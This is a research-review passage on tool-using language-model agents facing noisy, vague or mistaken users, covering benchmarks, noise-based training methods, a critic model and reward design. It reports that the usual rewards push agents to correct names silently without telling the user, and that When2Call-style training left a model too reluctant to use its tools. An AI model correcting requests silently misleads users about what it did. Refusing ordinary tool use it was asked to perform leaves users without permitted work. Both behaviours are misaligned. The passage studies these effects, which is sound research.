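Yang, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Ideal Instruction*, estimated how often real users are difficult by drawing 1,000 English conversations at random from WildChat, a collection of real chats with language models. GPT-5.4 labelled the users' behaviour and placed 22.6% of the conversations in one of six categories of difficult behaviour. The most common was leaving out necessary details, followed by including irrelevant details and asking for options that don't exist.

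The labels have no category for spelling, so a chat full of typos counts as ideal if the request is otherwise clear. The 22.6% therefore doesn't measure how often people mistype. Missing details were also the most common problem in the volunteers' requests behind NoisyToolBench, which makes that ranking more credible. However, WildChat users were mostly talking to a chatbot rather than an agent that could act for them.

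The researchers then built RUT-Bench, which has 234 tasks in 59 simulated systems such as shops and clinics. Each task has an ideal version and six difficult ones, making 1,638 versions in total. Conversations average only 1.7 user messages, but a task takes about six tool calls. The table shows average success rates for 19 models in three groups.

| Version of the request | Five commercial models (%) | Seven large open models (%) | Seven small or fast models (%) |
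|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 42.9 | 36.4 | 16.4 |
| Missing details | 23.5 | 17.8 | 7.3 |
| Nonexistent options | 31.8 | 26.5 | 11.3 |
| Contradictory demands | 33.7 | 29.1 | 11.6 |
| Too much information | 35.9 | 28.6 | 12.0 |
| Impatient or hostile tone | 38.1 | 31.6 | 12.6 |
| Changes of goal | 39.3 | 31.0 | 12.6 |

GPT-5.4, the best model overall, succeeded in 37.3% of all cases. It completed only 44.0% of the ideal requests, so difficult users aren't the main reason for the low figure. To pass, an agent has to make all the essential calls in an acceptable order and leave the system in the right state. Calls in the wrong order were the most common failure. The benchmark counts some tools as changes even though their names sound like lookups, so an agent can break the order by calling what looks like a search.

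Yang and colleagues call a request for a nonexistent option a "fabricated parameter". A user booking a room might ask for a "silent floor" setting that the hotel's system doesn't have. The task stays the same, so the agent should still complete the booking. With such requests, GPT-5.4's success rate fell from 44.0% to 35.5%, while DeepSeek-V4-Pro's fell by more than half, from 41.9% to 19.7%.

A misspelling can have a similar effect, because it can also produce a name that the system doesn't recognise. The agent should leave out a fabricated option, and preferably tell the user, but if an option is misspelled it should find the one the user meant. An agent trained to ignore anything it can't find would do well on RUT-Bench but badly with misspelled names.

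The large losses from missing details also need careful interpretation. The user's messages are written in advance, so they don't change when an agent asks a question, and the researchers criticise agents for asking instead of working out the answer from context. That criticism is fair if an earlier message contains the detail, but otherwise asking may be the right thing to do, as it was in AgentPerturb.

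Low scores are common in tests based on real user behaviour. In *Benchmarking LLM Tool-Use in the Wild*, Yu, Liu and colleagues tested 57 models, and none was more than 15% accurate. The users in their test combine several tasks in one request, spread what they want over several messages, and mix instructions with small talk. An agent that struggles with this behaviour may lose track of a value the user typed correctly three messages earlier.

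### Customers who are wrong about the facts

A user can also tell an agent something false, such as that mobile data is switched on when it isn't. To find out why their difficult personas caused failures, Xie and colleagues compared 139 pairs of conversations in which GPT-5.4 succeeded with the standard customer and failed at the same task with a difficult one. When customers gave little information or left the agent's wrong assumptions uncorrected, the agent often went wrong by trusting the customer's reports without checking them.

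These are associations, and the same behaviour often led to different mistakes. But the agents do seem to be responsible for the failures. Reviewers checked 150 of the failed conversations, judged 148 of the tasks valid, and found a clear mistake by the agent in 143. Such checks are worthwhile because simulated users can also make mistakes. In τ-Trait, an earlier test with difficult customers, the team found serious ones in 28% of 872 conversations.

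The same check removes the cases that would be most useful for studying value errors. If a simulated customer keeps giving a wrong size, date or payment method after the script has supplied the right one, the judges treat it as a fault in the simulation and discard the conversation. This is a sensible way to avoid blaming the agent for impossible tasks. But real customers sometimes insist on a wrong order number, and an agent with access to their account could often find the right one.

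### Which results apply to misspelled requests?

The studies use "user noise" for quite different things, so their headline losses don't measure the same problem.

| Study | What makes the user difficult | Misspelled words | Wrong names or numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Vague, contradictory, repetitive, off-topic or limit-testing messages | Not included | No separate category |
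| Xu and colleagues | Missing, irrelevant or incorrect content | Included with other "incorrect" content | Misspellings allowed, different values forbidden |
| Yang and colleagues | Missing details, nonexistent options, contradictions, too much detail, changing goals or hostility | No category | Nonexistent options only |
| Yu and colleagues | Combined tasks, scattered intentions and small talk | Not a listed behaviour | Not a listed behaviour |
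| Xie and colleagues | Lasting habits, such as revealing little at a time | Not a target of the search | Discarded if the user persists |

Only the "incorrect" messages in AgentPerturb provide direct evidence about surface typos in long tasks. The results for those messages suggest that typos do less harm in long tasks than missing information does. This fits the single-call results, in which typos reduced agents' accuracy somewhat but left most correct calls intact. However, the AgentPerturb results don't show that a longer task makes typos less harmful.

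The losses from missing details apply to misspellings only when a typo makes a value unreadable, as in "Dr. Sxxxh", not when it produces a plausible wrong value, such as "Dr. Smythe" for "Dr. Smith".

Contradictions can help an agent catch a value error. In the lamp and chair example, an agent that handles contradictions well would ask which item the customer means, while one that trusted the order number would return the chair.

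## Can agents be trained or built to cope with noisy requests?

Training can help agents cope with misleading tools and unreliable software, but there is little evidence that it helps with typos. In the most direct experiment, the gain on misspelled requests was so small that it could be due to chance. Other training methods and error checkers mostly target the agent's own mistakes rather than the user's. The usual reward also encourages agents to correct a request without checking with the user, because they get no reward for asking a question.

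### Training on misspelled requests

Robotics researchers often train a robot in a simulator while randomly varying properties such as friction, weight and surface texture, so that it is less likely to meet unfamiliar conditions in the real world. Zhou and colleagues applied this idea, known as domain randomization, to tool use in a training method called ToolRL-DR.

They started from ToolRL, a public recipe for reinforcement learning, in which a model tries a task, receives a score and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. The training works like this:

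1. The model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, receives a request and a list of tools, and writes four answers.
2. A program gives each answer up to 1 point for its format and up to 3 for the right tool name and arguments.
3. The program compares each score with the average of the four: advantage = (score − group average) / group standard deviation.
4. Training makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely.

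ToolRL's training set has 4,000 clean examples. Zhou and colleagues replaced some or all of them with perturbed ones and left the rest of the training recipe unchanged. They used 16 types of perturbation: typos, three kinds of rewording, six ways of adding confusingly similar tools, and six ways of making tools' names or descriptions misleading. ToolRL-DR-Full trained only on perturbed examples, while ToolRL-DR-Mixed kept about half of its examples clean.

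The table compares both versions with other models built on the same base. The last column shows accuracy when a tool has a misleading description.

| Training | Clean requests (%) | With typos (%) | Lost to typos (points) | Misleading description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct) | 60.8 | 55.8 | 5.0 | 20.6 |
| ToolRL, clean examples | 63.8 | 56.3 | 7.5 | 19.6 |
| ToolRL-DR-Mixed | 65.8 | 57.3 | 8.5 | 45.1 |
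| ToolRL-DR-Full | 64.3 | 60.3 | 4.0 | 46.1 |

Training only on perturbed examples reduced the loss from typos from 7.5 points to 4.0, or from a net 15 requests to 8 out of 199. The 95% interval on each loss is about ±9.5 points, so the improvement could be due to chance. The model trained on a mix of clean and perturbed examples lost more than the one trained on clean examples alone, and the untrained model lost only 5.0 points.

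Accuracy on the misspelled requests rises with the share of perturbed training data, from 56.3% to 57.3% to 60.3%, but the difference between the lowest and highest figures is only eight requests.

In Zhou and colleagues' results, the mixed version lost an average of 4.9 points on observation perturbations, the group that includes typos and rewording, while the clean version lost 2.0 and the fully perturbed version 0.9. This contradicts their statement that the mixed version falls between the other two on this group. They also compared the clean and fully perturbed versions request by request and found no significant difference for this group.

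The gain on misleading descriptions is much clearer, from 19.6% to 46.1%. A further experiment suggests that training on examples of the specific problem helps. Models trained on typos, rewording and extra tools got 23.0% of the requests with misleading tools right. Including misleading tools in a training set of the same size raised this to 30.3%.

Repeating the same comparison with typos left in or out of the training data would show whether typo examples help. The fully perturbed version was probably trained on too few of them for a fair test. If its 3,905 training examples were split evenly, about 244 contained typos. Each training run took a little over nine hours on two workstation graphics cards, so it would be practical to train a version on several thousand typo examples.

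### Training in noisy conversations

In *Learning to Act under Noise*, Chen, Cai and colleagues (2026) trained agents on whole conversations rather than single calls. Their method, NoisyAgent, adds noise to both the simulated user and the tools.

The noise is much the same as in AgentNoiseBench, which also has no typos. Before a task starts, the system makes the simulated user vague, inconsistent or long-winded, without changing the goal. During the task, it randomly corrupts some tool results.

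The agent makes many attempts at each task. At first they are all clean. The system then introduces noise and tracks the gap

Δ = success rate on clean attempts − success rate on noisy attempts.

When the gap falls below 5 percentage points, the system makes the noise harder and adds it to more of the attempts, up to half.

NoisyAgent calculates advantages separately for clean and noisy attempts. Suppose six of eight clean attempts succeed, but only two of eight noisy ones do. If all 16 were in one group, every success would have an advantage of 1. With separate groups, a noisy success has an advantage of (1 − 0.25) / 0.43 = 1.7 and a clean one has 0.6, so the agent learns more from a noisy success than from a clean one.

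The researchers tested the agents on τ²-bench, VitaBench, and the noisy versions of both in AgentNoiseBench. The table gives average success across six areas, such as retail and deliveries. "Ordinary training" means training with the same learning algorithm but without noise.

| Model | Training | Noisy tests (%) | Clean tests (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | None | 14.9 | 19.3 |
| Qwen3-8B | Ordinary training | 22.1 | 28.6 |
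| Qwen3-8B | NoisyAgent | 25.9 | 29.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | None | 21.5 | 28.7 |
| Qwen3-32B | Ordinary training | 27.5 | 35.9 |
| Qwen3-32B | NoisyAgent | 32.1 | 37.7 |

NoisyAgent beat ordinary training in all six areas, for both models, on both noisy and clean tests. Its average advantage was about 4 to 5 points on noisy tests and 1 to 2 points on clean ones. But ordinary training accounted for more than half of the total improvement on the noisy tests.

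Chen and colleagues don't report separate results for user noise and tool noise, so the gain could come entirely from coping with bad tools. Their one detailed example suggests this. A customer wants to return a keyboard and a mouse, and the tools sometimes produce errors and corrupted data. The untrained agent finds both orders and gets the customer's confirmation, but then starts recommending desk lamps and never processes the return. The trained agent processes the return of both items.

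In the same area, only the trained agent completed 23 of the tasks. In 78% of these, the untrained agent had gathered the right information but never took the final step, so misunderstanding the customer was evidently not its problem.

The gains may also depend on how closely the training resembled the test. The two papers use similar noise and share several authors. The main text describes synthetic training tasks, but according to an appendix, the tasks came from τ²-bench and VitaBench. If the appendix is right, the comparison with ordinary training is still fair because both methods used the same tasks, but the results may not carry over to unfamiliar tasks or misspelled requests.

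Too much noise during training can undo its benefits. Qwen3-8B succeeded in 13.3% of noisy delivery tasks when trained with noise in every attempt, compared with 16.0% when trained without noise and 21.5% with the full method. ToolRL-DR-Full, however, was trained only on perturbed examples without obvious harm. Its tasks needed a single call, so the model probably still succeeded often enough to learn. In a long conversation, heavy noise may leave too few successes to learn from.

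### Teaching an agent to repair a failed call

Su, Wan and colleagues (2025), in *Failure makes the agent stronger*, used a method they call structured reflection to train models to diagnose and correct failed tool calls. They took conversations with correct calls and damaged them by making a call too early, repeating one, leaving one out, or corrupting a call's arguments. A language model then wrote the tool's error message, and the agent had to explain briefly what went wrong and produce the right call.

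In one example, a user wants the potted plants in the backyard watered. The agent checks the plants' water level but leaves the location empty, and the tool returns an error. The agent should notice that the location is missing and fill in "backyard".

The reward is roughly

reward = content score × format score.

The content score measures how closely the diagnosis and any final message resemble their references, and whether the calls match exactly. The format score falls if the agent leaves out a required part or makes too many calls. If the result is close to zero, the agent instead gets some credit for overall similarity, so it can learn from near misses.

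The table shows results before and after training on about 5,000 examples. The first two columns of results give the share of failed calls that the model repaired. The last column gives its accuracy on BFCL's multi-turn conversations.

| Model | Repaired in one try (%) | Repaired within five tries (%) | BFCL multi-turn (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.7 → 4.7 | 6.8 → 26.4 | 5.1 → 7.1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 2.4 → 9.3 | 8.0 → 11.4 | 11.0 → 14.9 |
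| Qwen3-4B | 9.6 → 14.9 | 10.6 → 19.5 | 16.3 → 20.8 |

All three models improved, but even the best repaired only 15% of failed calls on the first try. Needing several tries may be acceptable for a weather lookup but not for a payment.

User typos caused none of these failures. Su and colleagues damaged only the agent's calls, so the right value was normally still in the conversation. If a customer mistypes an order number, the conversation may not contain the right one. The method also relies on an error message, and a valid but wrong value like "Columbia, MD" doesn't produce one.

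When a mistyped value does cause an error, this training could make matters worse. Suppose an account number fails its check digit. Several one-digit changes would make it valid, and the agent can't tell which is right, so it should ask the user. But every training example ends in a corrected call, and the reward penalises an answer without one. A prompt that the researchers tested as an alternative to training is even stricter and requires exactly one corrected call, with no other message to the user.

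### A second model that checks each reply

In *ToolCritic*, Hamad, Xu and colleagues (2025) left the main agent unchanged and trained a smaller model, based on Llama 3.1 8B, to check each of the agent's replies for eight types of error before the user sees it. The smaller model explains any error it finds, and the agent then revises its reply once.

To train the critic, the researchers had Claude 3.5 Sonnet insert one mistake into the assistant's part of each of 2,400 correct conversations. They added an equal number of conversations without mistakes. The critic found about 90% of the inserted mistakes in a test set, and about 80% of its warnings were right.

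The researchers then tested it on real mistakes made by three larger models. A conversation counts as a success if the agent makes all the necessary calls correctly and takes no unnecessary action.

| Model | No feedback (%) | Self-correction (%) | Critic names the error type (%) | Critic explains the error (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 14.2 | 16.6 | 20.0 | 27.9 |
| Mistral Large 2 | 7.4 | 6.3 | 8.2 | 10.6 |
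| Llama 3.1 70B | 5.5 | 3.9 | 3.9 | 10.2 |

The critic's explanations nearly doubled Claude 3 Sonnet's success rate, while asking the model to check its own work barely helped. The Llama result is unreliable because it averages only two runs and, judging by the published spread, one scored zero and the other about 20%. All three models are old, and a current agent would make fewer errors for the critic to catch.

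This experiment also left the users' messages unaltered, and it didn't test misspellings. The closest error to a misspelling is premature invocation, in which the agent calls a tool before it has the information it needs, though this involves a missing value rather than a wrong one. In one example, a user wants a bus from Vancouver to Seattle but gives no date, and the agent searches for 15 March. The critic should tell the agent to ask for the date. Premature invocation was the most common error the critic detected in Claude 3 Sonnet's replies.

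The critic may approve a call with a mistyped value because the value matches the conversation. It might also flag an agent that sensibly asks whether "Jonh" should be "John". Another of its error types, hesitation, covers an agent that has all the required information but delays the call, and such a question could fit that description. Hesitation was already the critic's most common false alarm.

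The critic has to check some calls after they have run, because one type of error is misreading a tool's result. But for a payment, the developer would have to run the check before the call goes through.

Hamad and colleagues designed the critic for the 40 tools it was trained on and don't claim that it works with new ones. It also delays every reply.

### How the reward teaches silent repair

In the earlier example of an e-mail to "Jhon", the user meant John 88% of the time and Jon the rest. If the reward is 1 for the right call and 0 for anything else, writing to John earns 0.88 on average, while asking the user earns 0.

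Suppose the user means John, and in a group of four attempts the agent writes to John three times and asks the user once. The scores are 1, 1, 1 and 0. The three calls each get an advantage of about 0.6 and the question gets −1.7, so training makes the question less likely. Even if John were the right choice only 51% of the time, guessing John would still score higher on average than asking.

Training an agent on misspelled requests teaches it to correct them, which is what a developer wants for "teh". But suppose a clinic has patients called Danial and Daniel, and the training data contains many misspelled names but few unusual ones. The agent learns that "Danial" usually means Daniel, and may open the wrong patient's file when a user has typed the name correctly.

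ToolRL-DR shouldn't often teach a model to correct names without telling the user, because its typos are supposed to leave names unchanged. But at least one test request contained misspelled names. If the training data contained similar errors, the model earned as much reward for correcting a name silently as for mentioning the correction, because the reward covers only the format and the tool call.

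ToolRL-DR training reduced wrong responses when tools failed, but it may also make an agent ask less when a name is doubtful. Zhou and colleagues didn't test this. Across six kinds of simulated failure, such as timeouts, the clean-trained model gave 808 wrong responses and the fully perturbed one 702. Of these, replies without a tool call fell from 380 to about 240, while wrong calls rose from 428 to about 462, so the perturbed model may have learned to act instead of writing to the user. Trying again is often the right response to a timeout. In one case, the clean-trained model instead asked the user to repeat an access code that was already in the conversation.

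### Giving credit for a question

A better reward would let the agent ask and then score what it does with the answer. It could use the same quantities as the earlier rule for when to ask: *p* for the chance of a wrong value, *L* for the cost of acting on it and *c* for the cost of asking. The rewards would be:

- right call without a question: 1
- wrong call: 1 − *L*
- question followed by the right call: 1 − *c*

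If the reward is 1 for a correct call, minus *L* if the call is wrong and minus *c* if the agent asks a question first, acting at once earns 1 − *pL* on average, where *p* is the probability that the call is wrong. Asking earns 1 − *c* if the answer makes the request clear, so the agent learns to ask when *pL* > *c*. The usual reward gives 0 for both a wrong call and a question, which sets *L* and *c* to 1. Asking would then earn more only if *p* were greater than 1, which is impossible.

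With *c* = 0.05 and *L* = 1, guessing John gives a reward of 0.88 and asking gives 0.95, so the agent learns to ask. It learns to act on "teh" without asking because the chance of a mistake is close to zero. For a bank transfer, the developer could set *L* at 20, and the agent would learn to ask whenever the chance of a mistake was above 0.25%.

The training examples would also have to change. In some, the user should type "Jhon" because the name is spelled that way, and some directories should contain both Danial and Daniel. Otherwise the agent can't learn how often an unusual spelling is correct. The simulated user must be able to answer the agent's questions, and enough requests must be free of errors that asking needless questions lowers the agent's score.

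None of the four methods does all this. NoisyAgent comes closest in one respect, because its agents can talk to the simulated user and the reward depends on how the task ends, so asking a useful question can increase the reward. But its noise doesn't include misspelled names or numbers, and the researchers don't count the agents' questions. Other work on training agents to ask questions has focused mostly on missing values. In the When2Call experiment by Ross and colleagues, such training also made a model too reluctant to use its tools.

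Even a well-designed reward can't teach an agent to spot a wrong value when nothing shows that it is wrong. Training tasks could include errors with a visible clue, such as a value that brings up an order for a chair when the customer wants to return a lamp, and give full credit only if the agent notices the error before it acts. When there is no clue, the developer has to make the software show one, such as the account owner's name.
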